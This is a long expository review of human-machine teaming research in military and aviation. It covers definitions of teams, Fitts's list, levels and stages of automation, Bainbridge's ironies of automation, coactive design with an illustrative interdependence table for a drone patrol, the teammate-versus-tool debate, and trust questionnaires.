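# Human-machine teaming research: theory, measures and evidence from military and aviation systems

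## What human-machine teaming is and why armed forces and aviation study it

Human-machine teaming is joint work by people and machines in which the machine has its own role and some freedom in how it carries it out. Researchers study how people and machines should share tasks and decisions, and when they perform better or worse together than either does alone. Many researchers come from human factors (the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them), others from psychology and computer science. "Human-autonomy teaming" and "human-AI teaming" are other names for the same thing. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reserves "human-autonomy teaming" for highly independent machines, but usage across the literature is too loose for that distinction to hold.

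General Atomics' press release *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (February 2026) reports that the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one of the company's uncrewed jets, an MQ-20 Avenger, over a data link during a flight. The pilot could move the jet's waypoints, order it to fly a combat air patrol (to guard an assigned area against hostile aircraft) and set it to engage airborne threats, which Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes as simulated. The press release is the manufacturer's account of its own product and gives no figures on errors or the pilot's workload.

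The pilot can safely order the patrol and go back to flying the F-22 only if they know what the uncrewed jet will do when an unidentified aircraft appears at the edge of the area, what its sensors tend to miss, and what happens if the link drops. The jet's software also needs data on where the F-22 is heading, what the patrol is there to protect, and which decisions the pilot has kept. According to Air Force Times, pilots are meant to delegate tactical tasks and keep command of complex decisions. That leaves open who or what will recognise that a decision has become complex.

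### What counts as a team

Thomas O'Neill, an organisational psychologist at the University of Calgary, and three colleagues found that researchers were also using the vocabulary of teams for ordinary automation. They therefore set three criteria for a review of the experimental literature, and 76 studies met them. O'Neill lists the criteria in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*: two or more members work interdependently toward a common goal; at least one member is an autonomous agent; and that agent has its own role and a degree of agency, meaning that it directs its own actions to some extent. His co-author McNeese asks for a "significant" degree of agency in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, but neither of them gives a threshold.

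Interdependence means that one member's success depends on what another does or tells them. The F-22 pilot who relies on the MQ-20 to cover one side of the sky is in danger if it leaves its position, and the MQ-20 cannot do its job without the pilot's orders. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, ranks the related terms by increasing interdependence, from co-existence to cooperation to collaboration, and treats teaming as collaboration with a social bond. O'Neill's criteria do not require a bond, but his full definition does require that members recognise one another as distinct members of the team. He concedes that the studies he reviewed did not always establish whether the human participants saw the machine that way.

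The common goal is harder to define than it seems. A review of a National Academies report on the subject, *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position while pilots destroy a target. Both aims serve one mission, but both should change if the enemy abandons the target. A machine that has only its own part of the plan may keep pursuing an aim that is no longer useful.

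By these criteria, the MQ-20 flight counts as a team for some of its orders but probably not for others. Any autopilot can fly to a new waypoint, but patrolling an area gives the jet a role because it has to choose where to turn and what to investigate. The company's president said the aircraft made "independent decisions" based on its onboard sensors, but the release does not describe any, so it is unclear how much agency the aircraft had.

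### Automation and autonomy, tools and team members

Automation carries out a fixed function in the way its designers specified. An autonomous agent chooses its own actions within a role, including in situations its designers did not specify. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with two machines a pilot might trust with their life. The pilot sets heading and altitude on an autopilot with little thought, much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman (the pilot of the accompanying aircraft).

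This example illustrates a practical difference, though it is not an experimental result. A pilot can check at any moment whether the autopilot is holding its heading, but can only predict what a wingman will choose to do next. The pilot therefore has questions about the wingman that nobody asks of an autopilot, such as whether it will help when needed and whether they both see the same threats. Lyons and colleagues treat the autopilot as a tool and the wingman as a potential team member. They also concede that all such machines run on algorithms, so the line between automation and autonomy is partly "in the eye of the human beholder". Designers can grant independence by degrees, function by function, and researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for any machine.

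Autonomy and humanlike behavior are separate qualities. Lyons and colleagues contrast Paro, a robotic baby seal that draws social responses from people but has almost no autonomy, with a warehouse cart that plans its own work but has no social relationships. McNeese likewise argues that an AI teammate need not resemble a human one.

### The working concepts

*Trust* is the pilot's attitude that the MQ-20 will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation, a definition McNeese takes from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. *Reliance* is what the pilot does, such as leaving the northern approach to the drone and searching elsewhere. Trust and reliance do not always match. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a planner's proposal to re-route an uncrewed aircraft once they could see the reason for it. The earlier correlation between their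 trust and their compliance then disappeared, so a questionnaire about trust would not have predicted what they did.

*Calibrated trust* matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. It might be high for a patrol in clear conditions and much lower when an enemy is jamming the sensors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. For example, a pilot might stop looking at the F-22's own radar because the drone reports no contacts, and so be less likely to catch something the drone missed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites several experiments in which advice from a decision aid improved people's performance when it was correct and led them to make the same error when it was wrong.

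*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The pilot sees a contact on the display, understands that it is closing on the drone, and expects the drone to turn toward it. A *shared mental model* is overlapping knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other's roles. It means the pilot doesn't have to ask why the drone turned, and the drone's software doesn't have to request an order for every move. *Transparency* is how far the machine shows what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. A short message that the drone has left its station to identify a contact, with low confidence that the contact is hostile, would support all the other concepts if the pilot has time to read it.

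### Why defence and aviation pay for the research

Military planners most readily cite speed as a reason to study human-machine teaming. Software can sort sensor data and propose a response faster than a staff of analysts, and the volume of data keeps growing. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), a think-tank report based on workshops and interviews with defence specialists, adds that US forces are small relative to the areas they have to watch. US Central Command alone covers nearly four million square miles.

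The shortage of people also shapes the aircraft programmes. In the "loyal wingman" concept, one pilot directs a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed jets, which fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. In 2023 the Atlantic Council counted at least one such programme in each of the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India. The US Air Force calls its version collaborative combat aircraft and intends to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The article describes a flight in October 2026 in which the pilot gave high-level orders to one of these purpose-built jets. Plans for this many aircraft change the research problem. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, argue that researchers should focus less on how many agents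 one person can manage and more on how the person and the agents can work well together.

Armed forces also study teaming because they want machines that can operate in defended areas, where a person has few chances to control them. Once an enemy jams the radio link, a drone has only its software and its last orders, so it must receive whatever information it needs about the pilot's intentions before then.

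Armed forces also study human-machine teaming because some of the machines can fire weapons. In July 2026 a collaborative combat aircraft fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) stressed that human oversight of weapon release remained in place. Such oversight protects people only if the overseer understands enough of the situation, early enough, to refuse. The same concern applies in civil aviation, where a crew that misreads its automation can crash an aircraft full of passengers.

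These reasons explain the interest in human-machine teams but are weak evidence that such teams work. The Atlantic Council argues for faster adoption, and most of the benefits it lists are expectations. Lyons and colleagues are more careful, writing that, in theory, fewer soldiers will be needed.

Military laboratories do much of the research together with universities. The Lyons paper has four authors, two from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the others from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. The Army's research laboratory contributed to the survey by Chen and colleagues. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025. Aviation and defence made up substantial portions of these, alongside games, healthcare and emergency response. Researchers examined performance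 most often, followed by trust.

### The National Academies report of 2022

The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing requested the fullest official assessment, concerned about the state of the research that designers of future systems would have to draw on. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, appointed an 11-member committee under Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness. The committee began in May 2021 and had nine months to review research on human-AI teaming for command and control across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, identify gaps and recommend priorities. The National Academies list the Department of Defense and NASA among the sponsors.

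The committee's charge excluded human-robot interaction and the teaming of crewed with uncrewed aircraft, so its conclusions apply to the F-22 and its drone only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good, because the committee drew heavily on four decades of research into how people work with many kinds of automation.

Its central argument is that AI performs poorly in situations its training did not cover, so people will have to direct and oversee it for the foreseeable future, but they often do this badly. They lose vigilance, trust the system too much or too little, understand it only in part, notice trouble more slowly and lose manual skills. Overseeing a machine therefore leaves them less ready for the unexpected events they are there to handle.

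The committee called for AI systems designed to support the team's coordination and communication as well as the task itself. It wanted people and machines to share an awareness of the environment, each other's tasks and each other's condition. It also recommended that systems be transparent in real time without overwhelming people with information, and that people and machines train together, including for rare and novel events. The National Academies set out research objectives for years 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, and called them prerequisites for safely introducing AI into critical operations.

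The committee expected its list of AI's technical limits to change, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022. But the committee's findings about human attention and skill do not depend on any one generation of software. A more reliable machine may even worsen the problems they describe, because it gives its overseer less to do.

### From autopilots to learning systems

For most of its history, the field studied how to divide work between people and machines. Designers decided which functions the autopilot should perform and which the pilot should keep, hoping to give the pilot less to do. But papers going back to 1969 described operators who fell "out of the loop" and were slower to detect and understand faults than people who had been controlling the system by hand. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing on the ironies of automation, observed that operators grow bored while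 the machine works and then face a burst of work when it fails. During the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, and a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration, documented how poorly even experienced pilots could understand the automation they flew with. The National Academies committee built its account of human oversight on this literature.

The idea of the machine as a partner developed more gradually. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* traces research on how people and automated systems collaborate to the 1980s, by some accounts, but for much of that time researchers treated the technology as a subordinate aid. They spoke more of teams as software took on roles that a person might otherwise fill, and Kargarnovin and colleagues see a move since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings toward applied work with higher stakes. A pilot who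 understands an autopilot can rely on that knowledge for years, but a system that keeps learning, or that receives new software between flights, can make its partner's mental model out of date. The field has also expanded to include language models. By 2023, the Atlantic Council noted, a US Marine Corps school was using war games to explore how these models could help people plan operations.

### The kinds of evidence

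Simulator experiments with whole teams can show whether changing the machine's behaviour changes how the team coordinates, because researchers can stage the same failure for every crew. In some of these experiments, called Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person plays the machine. O'Neill warns that the research he reviewed took place in laboratories, with student teams formed for the study and little at stake. Experiments with one operator and an automated adviser are narrower, testing when people accept bad advice or reject good advice. Reviews and meta-analyses, which pool many studies, can show how large and consistent an effect is, and whether a human and machine together outperform the human alone (augmentation) or either one alone (synergy).

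Military exercises and flight tests use trained crews and real equipment, so they can show whether a human-machine arrangement works at all outside the laboratory. It is harder to learn from them why it works when there is no comparison group. Accident investigators can reconstruct how one team failed, sometimes second by second, but they seldom see the many flights on which the same arrangement caused no harm. Field studies and surveys include people who have used a system for months or years, and can show whether they still check it.

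## Theories of how people and machines should share work

The oldest theory in the field is that each task should go to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Its critics noticed that handing over one task changes the tasks that remain, and most later theories are attempts to describe that change or design for it.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air navigation and traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. According to these statements, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning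 inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, at repetitive work, at storing information briefly and erasing it completely, at deduction and calculation, and at doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. For example, an uncrewed jet on patrol would hold its track and scan the sky, while the pilot directing it would judge what a contact was doing there. The rule has probably lasted because it is easy to apply. A 1997 review found that practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other method of allocating functions.

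Some entries in the Fitts list are out of date. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that computers could beat people at recognising faces under certain circumstances, and that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning. But Fitts and his co-authors had limited their claims to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, so a defender of the list can update it.

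Fitts's list also assumes that functions are separable, and updating the list does not fix this. David Woods and other critics call this assumption the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one function and leave the others unchanged. Pilots who leave scanning the sky to the jet, for example, no longer build up the picture they need to judge a contact. Comparing people with machines also creates a paradox. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the function precisely, and engineers can in principle build a machine for any function they can describe precisely enough. The method therefore tends to push people out of the system. Fitts recognised this paradox, and in 1962 he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

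De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory of which functions people end up automating, rather than as a method for designers. It describes aviation, robotics and driving well, since machines in those fields mostly handle data collection and routine control while people diagnose and plan. But correctly predicting what designers will automate doesn't establish that they should automate it.

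### Ten levels, then four stages

Fitts's list assigns each function to one party. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that a person controls remotely, where the division was seldom so clean. No robot of the time could do one-off undersea jobs on its own. They recommended adding modest computer aids to remotely controlled vehicles and keeping people for planning and decisions. Their ten levels describe how much of a decision the computer takes over, here in the wording that later writers use:

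1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether it informs the person.
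10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The scale distinguishes between designs that a phrase like "human in the loop" could equally describe. Suppose the jet's software proposes leaving the patrol area to identify a contact, and the pilot is too busy evading a missile to read the message. The jet would stay in the area at level 5 but leave at level 6.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Neill and colleagues later used the scale to grade agents as having no autonomy up to level 4, partial autonomy at levels 5 and 6, and high autonomy from level 7. This gives a rough threshold for "agency", which O'Neill's criteria for a team don't define, though the threshold is odd because a level 5 machine can do nothing without approval. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* argues that the scale neglects the human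 side and is too coarse for complex interactions.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) and sets a level of automation for each. A patrol jet might use high automation to gather information, low automation to choose whether to fire, and high automation to carry out the order. The designer proposes a level for each stage and first considers how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. The designer then considers the machine's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision and the ease of integrating the system. This reverses the priority in Fitts's list, where the machine's superior performance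 is enough to justify automating a function.

The separation works less well when one stage determines another. Software that sorts twenty contacts by threat and displays the top three counts as analysing them, but it has also made most of the pilot's choice. A designer could specify a low level of automation for choosing while the pilot approves whatever is at the top of the screen. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher on automation levels, agree that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to focus less on artificial tasks and more on the problems of real operating environments. Other researchers have pooled experiments to test the model's predictions.

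Neither scheme requires the levels to stay fixed. If either the pilot or the jet could do a job acceptably, they can trade it as conditions change. Lyons and colleagues describe adaptive automation that switches on when physiological signs suggest a person's workload has passed a preset threshold. This relieves an overloaded pilot, but it adds the task of keeping track of whether the pilot or the jet is doing the job.

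### The person who is left over

A level of automation defines what the person still has to do, but not what condition they will be in when they have to do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined this problem in industrial plants, arguing that automation may expand the difficulties with human operators that designers hoped to eliminate.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may be a novice when a takeover is needed. Taking over also requires a current sense of what the process is doing, which people acquire by controlling it. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel for the process.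 An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Nor can people keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to check those decisions.

Much of this was already in the report that contained Fitts's list. Although the list is known for dividing work by comparative advantage, the report gave several reasons not to do so mechanically. De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. The group also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose manual skill, and wrote that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic shortly beforehand.

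Bainbridge's argument is strongest where takeovers are rare, sudden and demanding. Designers can avoid this problem by removing the need for a takeover. If a jet that loses its data link can fly itself home, the pilot's lack of practice at steering it matters little. Designers cannot do the same for deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile, if a person has to make that decision. Training is another option, and Bainbridge considered both simulators and regular periods of manual control. But people cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so she favoured teaching general strategies over specific responses.

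People are poor at monitoring machines, so some engineers propose that the machine monitor the person instead. One example is an automatic system that pulls a fighter out of a dive when the pilot is about to hit the ground. The pilot still does the flying and so stays in practice. But designers can build such a system only for errors they can define in advance.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's reasoning from automation to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all of these to suppress variation in how people perform, yet few would work if people did not adjust them to circumstances. A pilot who departs from the checklist because the aircraft is behaving strangely may be the last safeguard. But variation also causes accidents, and engineers who accept the argument still have to tell useful adjustments from dangerous ones before they know the outcome.

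In 2017 Mica Endsley, who later chaired the National Academies committee, described what she called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseer is to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Bainbridge's argument rests largely on lost practice, whereas Endsley's would apply even to a pilot who had flown the jet by hand that morning, because a busy person has good reason to attend to something other than a machine that almost never needs intervention.

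Even if the conundrum is true, making automation more reliable can still improve safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and its overseer misses 1 failure in 10, so 1 flight in 10,000 ends badly. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, and the overseer becomes so inattentive that they miss half the failures. Now 1 flight in 20,000 ends badly, which is half the original rate. With these starting figures, a tenfold gain in reliability could never make the total worse, because even if the overseer missed every failure, the rate would only return to 1 in 10,000.

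The conundrum does undermine any safety case that counts the overseer as a dependable backup. It is also a more serious problem in combat than in this arithmetic, which is based on a steady rate of failures. An enemy who learns to deceive the jet's sensors can make the jet fail repeatedly on the same day, when an alert pilot is most valuable. The argument would not hold if the pilot's other work kept them using the same information as the jet, since they would then be up to date without having to monitor anything.

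### From dividing work to coordinating it

Sidney Dekker and David Woods concluded in 2002 that developers should stop asking who does what and instead ask how automated systems could become "team players" that coordinate their work with people. De Winter and Dodou report two objections. Gavan Lintern argued that anyone who abandons function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten levels, pointed out that nobody had yet usefully defined human-machine cooperation.

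Some of those terms come from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues. The paper starts from a "basic compact", the usually unspoken agreement among people in a joint activity to commit to a common goal and to prevent breakdowns in coordination. A machine's first challenge is to enter into that compact. For instance, a patrol jet that can no longer cover its sector should report this before the pilot relies on it.

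The remaining nine challenges concern what is needed to keep the agreement. The machine needs a model of what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty. It must act predictably, and people must be able to direct it. It must make its own status and intentions obvious and pick up the corresponding signals from others. When the situation changes, it should be able to negotiate goals, and the planning software should let people and machines revise a plan together. It should help manage attention, for example by holding back a routine fuel report while the pilot is under attack. Finally, all members must limit the effort spent on coordination, because a pilot whose jet explained every turn would have too little time to fly.

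These demands conflict. Klein and colleagues noted that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. A jet that adjusts its search pattern to suit a particular pilot may search better, but the pilot then has to work out what it has learned. Theorists of interactive team cognition go further and treat a team's understanding as existing in its communication.

*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, comes closer to a specification than the ten challenges do. Its method starts with the interdependence between team members and uses it to work out what each member must be able to see, expect and influence. A member is *observable* if others can perceive the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task. It is *predictable* if others can rely on its actions when planning their own, and *directable* if others can change what it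 does. The requirements apply in both directions, so the jet also needs to receive the pilot's status and intentions.

Designers record the analysis in an interdependence table. They break the job into tasks and rate each possible performer as able to do the task completely, able to do it unreliably, able to contribute only with help, or unable to do it. They then rate the other team member's support as impossible, required, or optional but useful for speed or reliability. Johnson's group used this method to build its entry for a simulated disaster-response contest run in 2013 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and came first among 26 teams. The win is encouraging evidence, but it does not show how much was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill.

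### An interdependence table for one patrol

The example below assumes a jet with good sensors, a data link that an enemy can jam, and rules that let only the pilot decide whether to fire. The ratings are illustrative and do not describe any actual aircraft.

| Task | If the jet performs it | If the pilot performs it | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the area | Can do it all; the pilot can improve reliability by reporting that the mission has moved | Can steer by waypoint, but only with the jet's autopilot | The pilot sees position and fuel, and can move the area with one order |
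| Detect an aircraft | Can do it unreliably; the pilot's own radar can fill gaps | Can do it unreliably; the jet extends the pilot's view | The jet reports where its sensors are blind as well as what they find |
| Identify it | Needs help; the pilot may know of friendly flights that the jet has no record of | Can do it unreliably; the jet can take a closer look | The jet shows its evidence and its uncertainty, and the pilot knows when it will leave its station to look |
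| Decide whether to engage | Cannot do it under the rules | Needs the jet's track of the target | The pilot sees how much time is left and knows that the jet will hold fire if no answer comes |
| Break off | Can do it all; the pilot can warn of threats it has missed | Can order it, but the jet must carry it out | Either can start it, and both know the route if the link fails |

The table shows which tasks would fail if the link were jammed. The jet could still patrol, search and leave, with some loss of reliability, because support for those tasks is useful but not required. Identification and the decision to engage would fail because both require something from the other team member. A designer who wants the jet to keep identifying aircraft must load the schedule of friendly flights before takeoff and accept that the schedule will go out of date.

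The row for detection also shows whether a jet reports the sectors it cannot see, which a level of automation does not show. Two jets could search at the same level, with one reporting only contacts and the other also reporting those sectors. A pilot working with the first jet cannot tell an empty sky from a blocked sensor, which makes automation bias more likely.

A weakness of this method is that designers can analyse only the tasks they have thought of, and an autonomous agent will also meet others. For example, the table has no row for an enemy aircraft that signals surrender. Designers can add rows, but each one takes effort and the ratings depend on their judgment. Unforeseen dependencies therefore pose the same kind of problem for this method as the unforeseen faults Bainbridge described.

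### Teammate or tool

Engineers can use coactive design to decide what to build, but it does not settle what to call the result. The dispute over the name is older than most of the theories, and Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces it to two computing pioneers. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider proposed that people should think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities supplement their own. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart described computers as one part of a system, along with language, methods and training, that increases a person's abilities.

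Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of the word "teammate". He doubts that designers can build machines that live up to it, and expects users to be misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", because these names make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person remains in control. Part of the case against "teammate" concerns responsibility. When a human wingman fires on a friendly aircraft, investigators can ask what he knew and a court can punish him. If a jet does so, calling it a teammate suggests that it shares the blame, although a jet can't be held responsible. The proposal for "meaningful human command" addresses a similar worry.

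Shneiderman also rejects the idea, which he finds in the ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and tells designers to aim for high levels of both. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer controls the picture. This works because the photographer is holding the camera and can usually take another shot. A pilot remotely directing a jet may have neither advantage when the communications link is jammed.

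The National Academies committee defends the word "teammate" in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of its 2022 report. A soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of them has a role that must adjust to what the soldier does. An AI system can have such a role, and the committee expects the need for coordination to grow with the machine's capabilities. Thinking of AI as a teammate leads designers to consider mutual support and backup, which the word "tool" leaves out. The committee denies that "teammate" implies equal authority or ability, and notes that armed forces have long worked with animals. It concedes that the AI of the time fell well short of the criteria for an effective teammate.

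The animal comparison supports the defenders on one point, because a handler can work closely with a search dog without anyone holding the dog legally responsible. It is a weaker answer to the worry about trust. The National Academies quote a definition of how "teammate-like" a machine seems to its operator, which includes being interdependent, communicative, synchronised, altruistic and benevolent. Engineers can build and test the first three. But a pilot who perceives the jet as benevolent may expect it to come to the rescue when its software contains no such behaviour. Lyons and colleagues are more hopeful about this social response, since they think human habits of cooperation can make joint action more fluid.

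Recent writers have mostly tried to treat AI as both a tool and a teammate. Gao and colleagues do this under human leadership, with people setting the fundamental goals and making the critical decisions. They also describe the highest form of collaboration as a "horizontal partnership" in which people and machines share authority. It is hard to see how shared authority fits with human leadership when the person and the machine disagree. Formal authority also doesn't solve the problem Bainbridge raised, because a pilot with the right to overrule the jet may lack the awareness to know when to do so.

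Tong proposes that lasting gains will come when AI becomes an internal part of a person's own thinking, so that the two form a single agent. The person would no longer have to decide whether to trust a partner, but might also lose the separation needed to doubt the machine's advice. The preprint makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Tong calls choosing between tool and teammate a "fundamental architectural choice", but says that both designs require the person to understand what the machine is doing and why, and the machine to take in the person's goals. On the patrol, both camps would ask for nearly everything in the last column of the table. Their practical disagreement is narrower than their rhetoric suggests, and is about how the word "teammate" affects the people who hear it.

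### What each theory predicts

De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of cooperation are hard to falsify. That is a fair criticism of some of the writing, but researchers can draw a testable prediction from each of the main ideas.

If Fitts's list is good advice, a human-machine team should perform better when each function goes to whichever party does it better alone. A team that did worse after such a reallocation would be evidence against the list. The four-stage model predicts that the effects of automation depend on which stage is automated as well as on how much. When the machine fails, people who had help gathering information should recover better than people who had the same level of help choosing what to do. Equal recovery would suggest that the stages add little to a single scale of automation.

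Researchers can test Bainbridge's argument separately from Endsley's by changing one condition at a time. If Bainbridge is right, operators who have recently practised manual control should take over better than those who have not when the same machine fails in the same way. Endsley predicts that, among operators with equal practice, those who have been overseeing a more reliable machine will take over worse. Her claim is expensive to test because the experiment has to run long enough for operators to see the machine as reliable.

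Klein and colleagues, like the designers of coactive systems, predict that a machine will become more useful, even if its abilities stay the same, when it reveals more of its status and accepts more direction, until the messages take up more attention than they save. They expect the largest gain on tasks in which one member needs the other's help. They also predict that making a machine more independent without making it more open about its status and easier to direct can make the team perform worse. If a capable machine that works silently did just as well across tasks that require such help, that would be strong evidence against these predictions.

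Researchers can test the effect of the word "teammate" by giving two groups identical software and calling it a teammate in only one of them. Critics of the term predict that this group will accept more of the software's wrong advice and be less clear about who is responsible. Defenders predict that it will coordinate better, with more information offered before anyone asks for it. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* cites work suggesting that people accept an AI more readily when they see it as a teammate. That finding could support either side until someone checks whether the advice people accepted was right.

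## How trust is measured

An experimenter studying how calling software a "teammate" affects people must measure separately whether they trust the software more, whether they follow its advice more often, and whether the advice they follow is right. A high score on one measure can come with a low score on another.

### Trust as an attitude

Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 account of trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. Trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand completely. A pilot may trust a patrol jet because of its performance (it has found every contact so far), its process (its search pattern makes sense) or its purpose (its designers built it to protect the pilot's aircraft).

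Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other aspects of how well trust fits the machine. *Resolution* is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If jamming halves the jet's detection rate and the pilot's trust drops only from 70 to 65 out of 100, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pilot with specific trust may rely on the jet to hold its station but not to identify aircraft, and may trust it less for a while after a sensor fault.

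A single trust score can't show specificity, and it is hard to use even for measuring calibration. A rating of 70 out of 100 doesn't mean the pilot expects the jet to be right 70% of the time, so a researcher can't simply subtract the jet's actual reliability from the rating.

Trust and reliance differ most obviously when someone has no choice. A pilot who is evading a missile may distrust the jet's identifications but still accept them because there is no time to look at the evidence. An observer would record complete reliance. The opposite happens when a pilot who trusts the jet checks every contact because the rules require it.

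Trust ratings and reliance on advice track each other more closely when people have time and no competing task. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave laypeople science questions and doctors diagnostic cases, 30 problems each, with advice from a simulated AI. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, answered again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, the rate at which they switched to its answer correlated strongly with their previous trust rating (0.80 to 0.95). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

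Those correlations overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions, because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from the average switching rate at each trust level. Averaging hides differences between people and between problems, which make it much harder to predict what one doctor will do with one diagnosis.

### Questionnaires

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the field's standard trust questionnaire in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven include "The system is reliable". Researchers usually reverse the scores for the distrust items and average all twelve. One weakness is that the item about familiarity with the system measures experience rather than trust, since a person can be very familiar with a machine they distrust. The distrust items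 also come first, which may influence the later answers.

Kristin Schaefer designed her Trust Perception Scale to measure trust in robots specifically. Respondents estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will, for example, be dependable, provide feedback or malfunction. The full version has 40 items and the short one has 14. After reversing the scores for items such as "malfunction", the researcher averages the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Percentages are somewhat easier to compare with a robot's record than agreement ratings are. However, Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research in which people defined the same words differently and found some questions ambiguous. They suggest briefing respondents and defining terms beforehand.

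Respondents may also decide that a question doesn't apply to the robot. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used the 14-item version and assigned a trust score of 50% to anyone who marked every item "N/A". Someone who thought none of the questions applied would therefore get the same score as someone who half trusted the robot.

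In Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, respondents rate from 0 to 7 how well words describe a machine, or answer "does not fit" if a word does not apply. Researchers score trust in the machine's competence, which includes words like "reliable" and "skilled", separately from moral trust, which includes "ethical" and "sincere". Separate scores are useful when a jet finds targets very well but a pilot would not trust it near civilians. However, the "does not fit" option leads to missing data. If one pilot rates the jet's sincerity and another answers "does not fit", their moral trust scores are based on different items.

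The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, developed the nine-item Trust of Automated Systems Test for military testing, where crews have little time for forms between sorties. Some items concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently, and others concern understanding, such as whether the respondent knows its limitations. A crew with high performance scores and low understanding scores may be relying on a good record that they could not explain, which is useful to know before conditions change. The understanding items measure whether people feel they understand the system, so a confident crew with a wrong idea of its limits would still score well on them.

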